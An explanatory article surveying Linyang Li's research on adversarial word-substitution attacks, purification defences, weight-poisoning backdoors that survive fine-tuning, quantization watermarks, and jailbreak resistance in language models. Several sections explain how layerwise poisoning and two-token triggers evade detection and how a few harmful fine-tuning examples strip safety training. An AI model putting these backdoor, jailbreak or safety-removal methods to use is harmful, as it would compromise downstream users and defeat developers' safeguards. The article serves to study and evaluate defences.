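# What Linyang Li's research implies about the robustness and safety of language models

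## Who is Linyang Li, and what has the research studied?

Linyang Li is a computer scientist who works on language models, the programs behind text classifiers and chat assistants. Li did doctoral work at Fudan University in Shanghai and, between 2020 and 2024, wrote or co-wrote several papers on how these models fail. Some concern attackers who reword an input to cause a model to make mistakes, or who tamper with a model before passing it on. Others concern assistants that give harmful answers, or that make up answers when they lack the information.

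In a profile on Underline, a site for conference talks, Linyang Li lists Xipeng Qiu as doctoral adviser and "adversarial robustness studies in LLMs" (large language models) as a research focus. Qiu leads Fudan University's OpenMoss Lab, which grew out of the university's language-processing group and released MOSS, one of the first open-source conversational models in China. Li's author page in the ACL Anthology, the archive of the main conferences on language processing, lists 29 papers from 2020 to 2026. Qiu co-wrote 21 of them and is the last-named author of all five papers discussed here, so the research agenda is the group's as well as Li's.

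The early papers list Li only at Fudan. In January 2024, *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) listed Li at both Fudan and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute in the same city. Several other scientists publish under the same name. dblp's bibliography page, *Linyang Li*, lists the language-model papers alongside work on satellite navigation, photoacoustic imaging and gastric cancer, so a publication count taken from it would be too high.

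### From pre-training to release

The first stage of building a language model is pre-training. Developers run a neural network over a very large amount of text and adjust its parameters (or weights), the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until it predicts missing text well. BERT, which Google released in 2018 and which Li's early papers attack and defend, is a masked language model, which means its developers hid some words in each passage and trained it to fill them in from the surrounding words. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, predicts the next piece of text from what came before.

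Most organisations cannot afford to pre-train a model. Li, Song and colleagues (2021) observed in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* that most users therefore download weights that someone else has released, without considering whether the weights are trustworthy. A model whose parameters anyone can download, run and change is called an open-weight model. For example, a hospital could install Llama 2 on its own servers and adapt it to how its doctors write notes without sending any patient records to an outside company.

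Adapting a model in this way is called fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller dataset for a particular use. The user starts with the released parameters, θ, and adjusts them step by step to reduce the model's errors on the new dataset, producing a changed set, FT(θ). The user inherits whatever in θ fine-tuning does not overwrite. Fine-tuning is a much smaller job than pre-training. For example, in *InferAligner*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made finance, medicine and mathematics models from the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 with two passes over each dataset on eight graphics processors.

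BERT and Llama 2 are both stacks of layers. The base version of BERT has 12 and the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 32. Each model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. The layers then recalculate these lists in turn, taking the surrounding tokens into account, and each passes its results to the next. The lists a layer produces are its activations. Activations are recalculated for each input, while the model's parameters stay the same.

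Earlier researchers had found that the lower layers hold fairly general information about language and the upper layers hold more of the information needed for a particular task. Li and Song's group used that finding to decide where in BERT to plant an attack. InferAligner changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its parameters.

A text classifier differs from a chat assistant in that it ends with a small extra layer that turns the final activations into one score per label. The classifier outputs the label with the highest score, such as positive or negative for a film review, or spam or not spam for an email. Mistakes are easy to count because the list of labels is fixed.

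A chat assistant's answer can be almost any text, so a person or a program has to judge whether it is good. Wang and colleagues used another language model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, to judge whether each reply was harmful. Cheng and colleagues asked quiz questions and checked whether the reference answer appeared anywhere in the reply, a method that earlier researchers had found to agree with human judges about 90% of the time. Percentages for chat assistants therefore include some error from the judging, which mostly doesn't affect classifier accuracies.

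### The five papers

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong but a person would still read it correctly. For example, a spam filter might catch an email advertising "cheap" fake medicines but miss it once the seller changes the word to "inexpensive". *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) used one copy of BERT to find replacement words that would fool another. *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Song and Qiu, 2022; conference version 2023) used the same kind of model to defend against attacks.

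A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker hides in a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. For example, a supplier could train a spam filter to work normally but pass every message containing a certain pair of nonsense words. The 2021 paper on weight poisoning studies whether an attacker can plant a backdoor in BERT's parameters that remains after an unsuspecting user fine-tunes the model.

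Alignment means making a model behave in line with human values and intentions. An aligned assistant will tell a patient what a prescribed sedative does but will decline to help someone slip it into another person's drink. InferAligner and the "I don't know" (Idk) study by Cheng and colleagues are alignment papers.

In the table, EMNLP and ACL are conferences on language processing, and ICML is a conference on machine learning.

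| Paper | Year and venue | Question | Models tested | Li's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack, by Li and colleagues | 2020, EMNLP | Can one masked language model find word changes that fool another? | Mainly fine-tuned BERT, for classifying texts and for judging whether one sentence follows from another | First of five |
| Weight poisoning, by Li and colleagues | 2021, EMNLP | Can a backdoor outlast the user's own fine-tuning? | BERT classifiers for film reviews and spam | First of six |
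| Purification, by Li and colleagues | 2023, ACL | Can a defender undo word changes without knowing which attack made them? | BERT and its successor RoBERTa, for film reviews and news | First of three |
| InferAligner, by Wang and colleagues | 2024, EMNLP | Can activations from a safe model make another model refuse harmful requests? | Fine-tuned Llama 2; LLaVA, which also takes images | Third of nine |
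| Idk study, by Cheng and colleagues | 2024, ICML | Can an assistant recognise what it does not know, and admit it? | Llama 2 chat models | Seventh of ten |

In this field the first author has usually done most of the work, so the first three papers are probably Li's own projects, carried out with colleagues. Li contributed to the other two, but Pengyu Wang is first author of InferAligner, and Qinyuan Cheng and Tianxiang Sun share first authorship of the Idk study. Neither is good evidence of what Li in particular thinks about alignment.

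The five papers are also only a selection. The Anthology includes others, such as a 2021 comparison of defences against word substitution, which Li co-wrote, and a 2023 method for hiding a watermark in a model's weights, with Li as first author. No model that the five papers attack, defend or align is newer than 2023, and the base version of BERT is small enough to run on a laptop. Anyone who applies the results to the assistants of 2026 needs a separate argument that they still hold.

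### Robustness, safety and honesty

These papers measure different things that people often call "safety," and a model can do well on one measure while failing another.

Robustness is correct behaviour on hostile inputs. BERT-Attack and the purification paper both measure it by after-attack accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered them. Mislabelling a film review harms nobody, but the same weakness could do harm in other tasks, such as separating fake news articles from genuine ones, which one of the datasets in BERT-Attack tests.

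For InferAligner, safety has the narrow meaning of refusing to do harm. Its measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer. BERT-Attack also reports on a "success rate", but there the term means how often altered words cause a classifier to make a mistake, the counterpart of after-attack accuracy. The two percentages are therefore not directly comparable.

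In the Idk study, honesty means admitting ignorance. Cheng and colleagues calculate a model's truthful rate by adding the share of questions it answers correctly to the share it rightly refuses as unknown. Everyday honesty also includes not lying, but the study was designed to find gaps in knowledge and has no test to distinguish a mistake from a deliberate wrong answer by a model that knows the right one.

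A system can have one of these properties without another. A spam filter may be very robust, but it doesn't receive requests that it could refuse. An assistant that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless, which is why Wang and colleagues also report how accurately their models answer ordinary finance, medicine and mathematics questions. An assistant that gave correct instructions for making a poison and said which steps it was unsure of would be honest but unsafe.

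A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a harmful answer out of a model that would normally refuse. It concerns robustness because it is a hostile input, like an adversarial example, and safety because the attacker wants the model to fail to refuse. InferAligner is the only one of the five papers that includes a jailbreak test. Wang and colleagues combined 10 jailbreak prompts with 50 harmful instructions to make 500 attacks.

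Cheng and colleagues repeat a common formula for alignment, that an assistant should be helpful, truthful and harmless. Robustness is better understood as whether each of these qualities remains when someone is working against it. Li's three first-author papers study robustness in classifiers, where the only quality at stake is accuracy.

### Work since 2025

Most of Li's recent papers are on other subjects. The Anthology lists seven for 2025 and 2026, and six are about reasoning, writing code or reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning here means having a model attempt many problems and rewarding the answers that an automatic checker accepts.

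In *InternBootcamp*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) assembled more than 1,000 kinds of reasoning task, from ciphers to logic puzzles. (The first author is Peiji Li. Linyang Li, whose only listed affiliation is Shanghai AI Laboratory, is one of three corresponding authors.) Each kind of task has a program that generates new problems and another that checks the answers. Models that trained on more kinds of task reasoned better and learned faster.

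Another language model wrote most of these programs, and some were faulty. To filter them, the group had a model attempt the problems and discarded any task on which it scored above 85% or below 3%, since a very high score suggested that the task was trivial and a very low one that the checker was wrong. When people inspected tasks that passed this filter, they still found semantic errors in 18.8% of them. Unlike the reliability problems in Li's earlier papers, this one involves no attacker, but a model that trains against a faulty checker can be rewarded for a wrong answer.

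*Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists Li at Shanghai AI Laboratory and The Chinese University of Hong Kong. It studies whether AI agents, models that carry out a task by using outside tools, can plan around a deadline measured in clock time. In one text-based game, a model with 8 billion parameters beat one with 32 billion under the same time limit when the game responded instantly, because the smaller model could make more moves. With a delay of about 50 seconds per move, the larger model won.

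LongSafety is the exception among the seven. It is a 2025 dataset of 17,000 examples for training models to stay safe when they work with very long texts. Li is the sixth of its 14 authors.

No interview, talk or post by Li on AI risk or policy appears to be public. The 14 presentations on Underline are all of research papers, so the papers are the only evidence of Li's views. BERT-Attack describes reliable and robust networks as the ultimate goal of studying attacks, and the Idk study warns that untruthful answers could harm society. These statements are weak evidence of what Li thinks, because most papers in the field have a similar sentence in the introduction and these two have five and ten authors.

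## Is it easier to attack a language model than to defend it?

In Li's experiments, attacking was easier than defending. BERT-Attack cut a film-review classifier's accuracy from 90.9% to 11.4%. With the defence Li published two years later, a classifier labelled only 44.5% of reviews correctly under a strong version of that attack. How far these figures apply to real attackers depends on whether the altered texts keep their original meaning and whether the attacker has studied the defence.

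### How BERT-Attack works

BERT-Attack is a word-substitution attack that does not require the classifier's parameters. The attacker only needs to submit texts and see the score the classifier gives each label.

Li and colleagues begin by finding the words that matter most to the classifier. They mask one word at a time and record how far the score of the correct label falls. For a text S with correct label y, the importance of a word w is

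I(w) = o_y(S) − o_y(S with w masked),

where o_y is the classifier's score for y. The attacker works down the list from the most important word.

To find replacements, Li and colleagues feed the text to an ordinary copy of BERT and take its K most probable words for each position, where K is the candidate size. They leave the original word visible, unlike in BERT's pre-training, because a word that fits the sentence may still change its meaning. If "cat" is hidden in "I like the cat", for example, "dog" fits just as well. Opposites can also fit the same sentence, so for sentiment tasks they use a dictionary to remove antonyms.

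The attacker substitutes words greedily, making the best change available at each step and never going back. It tries each candidate in place of the most important word and stops if the label changes. If none changes the label, the attacker keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves to the next word. In one of the paper's examples, "I highly recommend it" became "I inordinately recommend it", and the classifier's label for the review went from positive to negative.

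On IMDB, a dataset of film reviews, BERT-Attack changed 4.4% of the words on average, or about nine words in a review of 215, and made 454 queries to the classifier per review. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced the main earlier attack, TextFooler, which picks near-synonyms without regard to context. TextFooler cut accuracy almost as far, to 13.6%, but changed 6.1% of the words and needed 1,134 queries, so BERT-Attack's advantage was mostly in efficiency.

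The altered reviews worked much less well on classifiers they were not made to fool, which still labelled 71% to 87% of them correctly. An attacker therefore usually has to query the real target, so a company could make the attack harder by limiting how many texts each user can submit.

### Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

Li and colleagues asked three people to label a mixture of original and altered texts, 100 of each from two datasets, to check whether people still read the altered texts correctly. On IMDB, the majority label was right for 91% of the original reviews and 85% of the altered ones. On MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, human accuracy fell from 90% to 70%.

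Replacing a single word can change the right answer in MNLI. In the paper's example, "Some rooms have balconies" became "Many rooms have balconies", which is a different claim. Li and colleagues concede that some of BERT's candidate replacements are antonyms or unrelated words.

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) argued that earlier studies should not have asked people whether the original and changed texts were "similar", because people may say yes to two long texts that differ by only a few words. They instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 meant "agree". TextFooler's changes scored 3.28. In one review, "riveting" had become "baffling" and a "romantic ride" had become a "sappy motorbike".

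They then made TextFooler's rules stricter. Each new word had to be much closer in meaning to the old one, the whole text had to stay closer to the original, and a grammar checker had to find no new errors. On IMDB, the attack success rate fell from 85.0% to 13.9%.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, showed people 100 of BERT-Attack's word substitutions in context. Only 7% of the substitutions scored as preserving the meaning. They counted an attack as valid only if all its substitutions were valid, so an attack with i substitutions would be valid with a probability of about 0.07ⁱ, or about 0.5% for two substitutions. Allowing for how many words the attacks changed, they estimated that under 2% of BERT-Attack's successes were valid.

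This standard is stricter than many attackers need. "Inordinately" means "excessively", so "inordinately recommend" would probably fail it, but no reader would conclude that the reviewer disliked the film. On IMDB, the substitutions lowered human accuracy by 6 percentage points and BERT's by almost 80. If only the label matters, changed meaning explains little of BERT's failure on film reviews. It explains more on MNLI, where human accuracy fell by 20 points and BERT's by over 70.

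Hauser and colleagues also reran BERT-Attack with a moderate limit on how much each new word could differ from the one it replaced. The attack's success rate fell from 79.4% to 20.7% on AG's News, a dataset of news items sorted by topic, and from 93.5% to 49.5% on Yelp reviews. So about three quarters of the successes on AG's News and about half on Yelp depended on looser substitutions. Some of those substitutions were probably fair, since a limit based on similarity scores also excludes some words that people find acceptable.

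Text classifiers remain vulnerable even when the attacker makes far fewer attempts than an algorithm needs. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), researchers asked people to write the word substitutions themselves, and many of these substitutions fooled the classifier while keeping the text's meaning.

### Why the defender has more to do

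Suppose an attacker can change any of 10 words in a text and has 12 substitutes for each. Each position then has 13 options, including the original word, so there are 13¹⁰ (about 138 billion) versions of the text. The defender needs the classifier to be right on all of them, because the attacker needs only one error. With 48 substitutes per word, the number of versions rises to 49¹⁰ (about 80 quadrillion).

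After ranking the words, a greedy attacker with 12 substitutes for each of 10 words tries at most 120 of the 138 billion possible versions of an email. The defender can't test all 138 billion for every incoming email, so they have to rely on a general property of the classifier.

Errors can also be easy to find even when they are rare. In *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022), researchers found similarly worded adversarial examples for 89.9% of the IMDB texts they gave to BERT. But random substitutions seldom caused mistakes. On another set of film reviews, 91% of texts had an estimated chance above 90% of keeping their label when the researchers swapped words at random. A developer who tested BERT only with random changes would think it was robust.

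The number of possible versions depends on which substitutes count as fair. If only two of the 12 substitutes for each word preserve the meaning, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, versions, few enough for a computer to check one by one. The attacker still needs only one version that the model gets wrong, but has far fewer to try.

### Retraining and purification

An obvious defence is adversarial training, in which the classifier is trained on adversarial examples with the correct labels. When Li and colleagues did this on MNLI, after-attack accuracy rose from 7.9% to 23.1%, while accuracy on unaltered texts stayed about the same. BERT-Attack still defeated the retrained model on most sentence pairs. Morris and colleagues tried the same with TextFooler's examples on film reviews and found no significant gain in robustness.

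Retraining of this kind also requires the defender to know which attack is coming. Adversarial purification, which researchers first developed for images, does not require this knowledge. The defender adds noise to every input and then reconstructs it, hoping to remove the attacker's changes along with the noise.

In Li and colleagues' version for text, the noise consists of masks. The defender makes several copies of the text (10 in the main experiments), masks random words in each and inserts extra masks between words. A single BERT model fills in the masks and produces classification scores for each refilled copy, and the system averages the scores. The group trained BERT to fill masks and classify texts at the same time. During training, they also added small disturbances to its internal representation of the words, chosen to make its task as hard as possible.

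The table gives BERT's after-attack accuracy under BERT-Attack, with and without this defence.

| Dataset | Candidate size (K) | Undefended | With purification |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 12 | 18.5% | 76.7% |
| IMDB | 48 | 3.2% | 44.5% |
| AG's News | 12 | 34.3% | 49.7% |
| AG's News | 48 | 14.1% | 22.5% |

The defence lowered accuracy on unaltered texts by about one percentage point. It worked well on long reviews and against a limited attacker, but badly on short news items and against an attacker with many candidates. Li and colleagues also tested RoBERTa, but their figures for undefended RoBERTa on AG's News are identical to those in the IMDB row. This is probably a copying error, so readers can't tell from the paper how much purification helped RoBERTa on news.

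Most of the benefit came from using several copies. In a smaller test on 100 reviews, purification with an ordinary BERT reached 13% accuracy under BERT-Attack with a single copy and 60% with several. Combining the two jobs in one model raised accuracy to 67%, and the extra disturbances in training raised it to 77%.

In the paper's example, purification left many of the attacker's words in the refilled copies, but the classifier still got the label right. The attacker also had to damage the text more, producing phrases that a human reader would notice were wrong, such as "the wonderful general sense to knows that oils can not last endless".

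Li's two papers differ on how a large K affects meaning. In 2020, Li and colleagues reported that raising K lowered an automatic similarity score by less than 2% and concluded that the candidates were all reasonable. In the purification paper, they wrote that a K of around 50 seriously harms the text and recommended tighter limits for future attacks. The later view fits the human ratings better. Hauser and colleagues found that a high score on the same kind of automatic measure did not guarantee that people would accept a substitution.

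Later researchers reported higher accuracy for purification, but part of the gain relied on information a real defender would not have. In *Adversarial Text Purification*, Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 rewrite the attacked texts. Against TextFooler with K at 50, accuracy on AG's News was 81.3%, compared with 34.9% for Li's method. But their main prompt gave GPT-3.5 the correct label. When they asked only for a paraphrase, accuracy was 52.7%.

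### What the attacker can see

Defences that combine several copies can average the scores or let each copy vote for a label, and the choice makes a large difference. In *MaskPure*, Gietz and Kalita (2024) used one model to fill the masks and another to classify, and tested different ways of combining 11 copies. On AG's News, under TextFooler with K at 50, their system scored 53.5% when it returned averaged scores and 84.0% when it returned only the winning label.

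Greedy attacks depend on small changes in the classifier's confidence score. If a substitution lowers the score slightly, the attacker keeps it and adds more. If the attacker sees only the predicted label, most substitutions appear to do nothing.

*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) had already reported this effect in a comparison of eleven defences under the same attacks. (The first author is Zongyi Li, and Linyang Li is fourth of eight.) The accuracy of one defence, SAFER, under the TextFooler attack rose from 31.8% to 78.6% when voting replaced averaging. The paper recommended testing defences with averaged scores, because nobody had yet built good attacks on voting systems. A company can still hide its spam filter's scores as a simple precaution, but it shouldn't assume that this makes the filter itself more reliable.

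Their benchmark also limited the attackers, including by capping queries and setting a much stricter similarity requirement than the purification paper did. Such rules can affect scores as much as a defence does. On AG's News under BERT-Attack, undefended BERT scored 27.2% in the benchmark, higher than the 22.5% that purified BERT scored in the purification paper. Percentages from different papers are therefore comparable only if the attackers followed the same rules.

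No defence in the benchmark was best against every attack, and on AG's News even the best defences against TextFooler and BERT-Attack left about half of the texts with the wrong label. FreeLB++, the group's own method, did best against TextFooler, with 51.5% accuracy compared with 19.1% for undefended BERT. It trains the classifier on larger internal disturbances than earlier methods did. RanMASK did best against BERT-Attack, with 49.5% accuracy.

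### What a certificate can guarantee

Unlike purification, RanMASK comes with a mathematical guarantee. Zeng, Zheng and colleagues, including Linyang Li, introduced it in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (2021). The system masks most of the words at random, classifies what is left without refilling the masks, repeats this many times and takes the most common label.

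The guarantee comes from counting how often the masks hide everything the attacker changed. Suppose a text has 40 words, the attacker changes five of them, and the system keeps four words in each copy. The probability that all four are unchanged is C(35,4) / C(40,4), or about 57%, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Those copies are identical to copies of the original text, so the attacker can only affect the other 43%. If the system gives the right label on more than 93% of copies of the original, it will still give that label on more than half of the copies of the altered text, whichever five words the attacker changed and whatever replaced them.

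The heavy masking is essential. If 30% of the words in a 40-word text were masked, as in MaskPure, only about one copy in 830 would have all five changes hidden.

In the journal version, which does not list Li as an author, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) certified over half of the AG's News texts against any change of five words. On SST2, a sentiment dataset, the limit was two words. *CERT-ED* (2024) deletes words instead of masking them and got better guarantees than RanMASK on four of five datasets. *RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to the ranking of search results.

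A certificate doesn't cover attacks that go beyond its limit. In *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023), an attack called MAYA reduced RanMASK's accuracy on AG's News to 19.8%. This doesn't contradict the certificate, which excludes almost half of the texts and any attack that changes more than five words. The certificate also limits only how many words change, whatever the new words mean. It therefore has to cover substitutions that turn the text into nonsense, which is why it can cover only a few words.

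### Attackers who know the defence

After-attack accuracy measures how well a system did against one particular attack, and a better attack could lower it. The strictest test is an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence.

Nobody appears to have published an adaptive test of text purification. Li and colleagues ran TextFooler and BERT-Attack on the complete system, so the attacker saw the scores that came out after purification. But they used standard versions of both attacks, which don't account for random masks giving the same text a slightly different score each time. Gietz and Kalita also used standard attacks. Moraffah and colleagues ran a test that was easier for the defense. They purified texts that had already fooled the undefended classifier, so the attacker had no chance to respond to the purification.

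There is some reason to think that an adaptive attacker would do better. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) found that a model trained on randomly masked texts was hardest to attack when it used one masked copy, and became more vulnerable as more copies were averaged. The paper concluded that the randomness mostly confused the attack and did little to make the model more robust. Li's results are mixed. Several copies worked far better than one, but adding more brought no further gain, and Li and colleagues suspected that smoother scores were helping the attacker.

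Attacks on chat assistants can succeed far more often when they are adapted to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that an assistant reads, such as a web page). Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search and a contest with more than 500 participants, and succeeded over 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences had let through as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks, but an adapted search succeeded against both more than 95% of the time.

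The 12 defences did not include text purification, so this is indirect evidence about Li's method. It is more direct evidence about how to test a defence. Nasr and colleagues criticise researchers for testing defences with fixed lists of known attacks or with generic attacks that use little compute. Wang and colleagues also used a fixed list of known attacks to test InferAligner against jailbreaks.

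Attackers of chat assistants also have more freedom than attackers of classifiers. A spammer's message has to convey its meaning to the person who receives it, so critics of BERT-Attack could fairly object that many of its successful attacks changed the meaning of the original text. Someone writing a jailbreak only needs the assistant to give a harmful answer, so the prompt can be strange or ungrammatical and doesn't have to preserve the meaning of any earlier text.

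## What survives when downloaded model weights are fine-tuned?

An attacker who can alter a model before anyone downloads it doesn't need to keep rewording inputs until one succeeds. The alteration must survive the user's own fine-tuning, and in experiments on BERT it often did, at least partly. Other researchers found that fine-tuning weakened the safety training of chat models, even when the new data was harmless. These experiments differ too much to establish that harmful alterations survive fine-tuning better than safety training does.

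### How a backdoor outlasts fine-tuning

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, studied weight poisoning, in which an attacker plants a backdoor in BERT's parameters and then releases them, perhaps as a copy of the official ones. A user who fine-tunes these weights on clean data to filter abusive posts sees normal accuracy, but someone can get an abusive post past the filter by adding a rare string such as "cf".

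The usual measure is the label flip rate, the share of inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class when the trigger is added. On SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, the rate was 100% after fine-tuning with common settings. Accuracy on clean text was 92.3%, compared with 92.9% for an unpoisoned model. The trigger could also be an ordinary name. In one test, adding a technology company's name, such as Nvidia or Airbnb, made the classifier label negative sentences as positive.

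Fine-tuning weakens a backdoor when the user's task and the backdoor pull the parameters in opposite directions. After one step of fine-tuning, the backdoor's error L_P changes by approximately

ΔL_P ≈ −η (∇L_P · ∇L_FT),

where L_FT is the error on the user's task, ∇ marks the direction in which each error rises fastest, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If the two directions conflict, their product is negative and the backdoor's error goes up, by more when η is larger. Kurita and colleagues' method, RIPPLe, penalises such conflicts while the attacker is still training the model. The full version, RIPPLES, also starts the trigger off with an internal representation borrowed from words that already signal the chosen label.

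A higher learning rate weakened the backdoor. When Kurita and colleagues raised it from 0.00002 to 0.00005 and used fewer examples per step, the flip rate for RIPPLES fell from 100% to 63.1%. For BadNet, an older method that simply trains on triggered examples, it fell to 39.5%. They suggested that users could protect themselves by fine-tuning at a rate close to the point where training breaks down. These settings also lowered an unpoisoned model's accuracy by two percentage points.

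### Li's deeper backdoor

In their 2021 weight-poisoning paper, Li and colleagues tried to build a backdoor that survives fine-tuning. Earlier attackers had trained their backdoors using only the model's final output, which mostly altered BERT's upper layers. Fine-tuning also changes mainly those layers, so it overwrites the backdoor.

Li and colleagues therefore applied the poisoning loss at every layer. They fed each layer's output to the same small classifier and trained every layer to give triggered text the attacker's label and clean text its correct one. (The paper's equations appear to swap the symbols for clean and triggered text, but its prose makes the aim clear.) After fine-tuning, the lower layers still reacted strongly to the trigger. The reaction faded only in the top few layers, as expected from their explanation.

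Li and colleagues also changed the trigger. Kurita and colleagues had proposed finding backdoors by adding each word in the vocabulary to some sample texts and looking for rare words that flip the label unusually often. This is feasible for BERT, which has 30,522 tokens. Li and colleagues made a trigger out of two tokens and trained the model to ignore either one alone. There are about 466 million pairs, so a search that takes an hour for single tokens would take about 21 months for pairs.

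A defender might not have to try every combination of tokens. The triggers in the experiments were pairs of rare tokens, and 1,000 rare tokens make only 499,500 pairs, about 16 times the work of the single-token search. But an attacker could instead pair two common words that seldom appear together. Li and colleagues showed that searching for single words fails, and argued that there are too many pairs for a wider search to be practical. They did not test any other kind of detector.

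The table gives label flip rates after fine-tuning. The learning rate was 0.0001 for film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB) and 0.00005 for spam (Lingspam and Enron). In some tests the attacker had the user's dataset, and in others only a similar one.

| Poisoned on | Fine-tuned on | BadNet | RIPPLe | Layerwise | Layerwise, two-token trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 12.0% | 18.0% | 56.5% | 54.5% |
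| IMDB | SST-2 | 14.4% | 16.0% | 51.0% | 42.0% |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 11.0% | 11.5% | 15.0% | 13.8% |
| IMDB | IMDB | 17.7% | 24.5% | 44.0% | 39.0% |
| Lingspam | Lingspam | 82.1% | 85.2% | 81.2% | 91.2% |
| Enron | Lingspam | 44.2% | 36.2% | 79.2% | 92.0% |
| Lingspam | Enron | 2.0% | 1.6% | 2.4% | 32.2% |
| Enron | Enron | 33.6% | 20.4% | 48.4% | 72.4% |

Even a clean model had a flip rate of 8.9% on SST-2 from ordinary mistakes, so BadNet's 12.0% means that fine-tuning had removed almost all of its backdoor. Layerwise poisoning preserved far more of its backdoor, but it lowered accuracy on clean SST-2 text from 92.5% to 89.5%.

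The method did badly when the attacker poisoned BERT with SST-2's short sentences and the user fine-tuned it on IMDB's long reviews. The flip rate was 15.0%, compared with 8.6% for a clean model. Adding ten triggers to each review raised it to 55.7%, but a reader would be more likely to notice ten stray strings than one. When the attacker and the user both used Lingspam, layerwise poisoning alone did no better than the older methods, and only the two-token trigger brought a gain.

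### Are these backdoors hard to erase?

On SST-2, Li and colleagues' layerwise backdoor was harder to erase than those of BadNet and RIPPLe, which is a narrower claim than their description of their backdoors as hard to erase. At a learning rate of 0.00002 all the methods worked, so a user with ordinary settings would have kept the older backdoors too. When the rate was raised, BadNet and RIPPLe fell below 50% at 0.00007, while the layerwise backdoor stayed above 50% up to 0.0001. Beyond that, BERT no longer learned the user's task properly. On this dataset, then, the layerwise backdoor largely defeated the remedy that Kurita and colleagues suggested, which was to raise the learning rate.

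However, they did not compare their method with the strongest earlier attack. They ran RIPPLe without the borrowed representation because they thought changing a word's representation directly would make the comparison unfair. In Kurita and colleagues' own tests at the harsher settings, borrowing the representation raised the flip rate from 10.3% to 55.8% when the attacker had only Amazon reviews to train on.

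The experiments also tested only one way of erasing a backdoor, a higher learning rate over three passes through the data. A defender could instead focus the retraining on the lower layers, where the paper's analysis locates the backdoor, but the experiments don't show whether that would work.

### A watermark that washed off

Two years later, Li tried hiding a signal in released weights to benefit their owner. *Watermarking LLMs with Weight Quantization* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses quantization, which stores parameters at lower precision so that a model needs less memory.

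Suppose the largest weight in a row is 1.27. A common 8-bit method rescales the row so that this weight becomes 127, then rounds the rest to whole numbers. A weight of 0.52 becomes 52, and so does any weight between 0.516 and 0.524. Li and colleagues trained the full-precision model to print a fixed message in place of an answer, but kept every weight within the range that rounds to its original whole number. The 8-bit version therefore did not change and worked normally. An owner could let people run that version, while anyone who used the full-precision weights, for example to develop the model further, would see the message.

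The watermark's message appeared for every test prompt in GPT-Neo, which has 2.7 billion parameters, and for 81% of them in the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA. After further training on ordinary text, it appeared for only 0% to 15% of prompts. Li and colleagues list this as the method's major limitation, although their introduction describes the watermark as difficult to wash off by fine-tuning.

The 2021 backdoor probably lasted longer because the user's data rarely contained its trigger, so fine-tuning did not correct the model's response to it. The watermark appeared on every prompt, so any ordinary training text was a counterexample to it. A version tied to particular inputs did survive a little better, at 8% to 15% compared with 0% to 2%. The narrow range allowed for each weight may also have made the watermark fragile.

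### Fine-tuning can weaken safety training

After pre-training a chat model, developers usually train it to refuse harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested whether a model still refuses after someone else fine-tunes it. They used the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers can fine-tune through OpenAI's service. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5.

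Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass over Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions and answers, without trying to make either model less safe. The share of replies with the worst rating rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers suggest that the models may have forgotten some of their safety training, or that training a model to be helpful works against training it to refuse.

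Deliberate attacks did much more damage. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised the share from 1.8% to 88.8%. Ten examples that encouraged obedience but contained no harmful content had nearly the same effect, and the moderation tools that Qi and colleagues tried did not flag any of them.

Mixing refusals into the training data made models safer, but not as safe as they were before fine-tuning. For GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned on Alpaca, it reduced the share of harmful responses from 31.8% to about 20%. InferAligner is an attempt to restore refusals after fine-tuning.

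### Does planted harm outlast planted safety?

Whether safety or a backdoor better survives fine-tuning depends on which published results are compared. Llama 2 still avoided the worst rating on 84% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on Alpaca, while Li's backdoor worked on 56.5% of SST-2 sentences after fine-tuning. By that comparison, safety lasted better. But Kurita and colleagues' backdoor worked 100% of the time after gentler fine-tuning.

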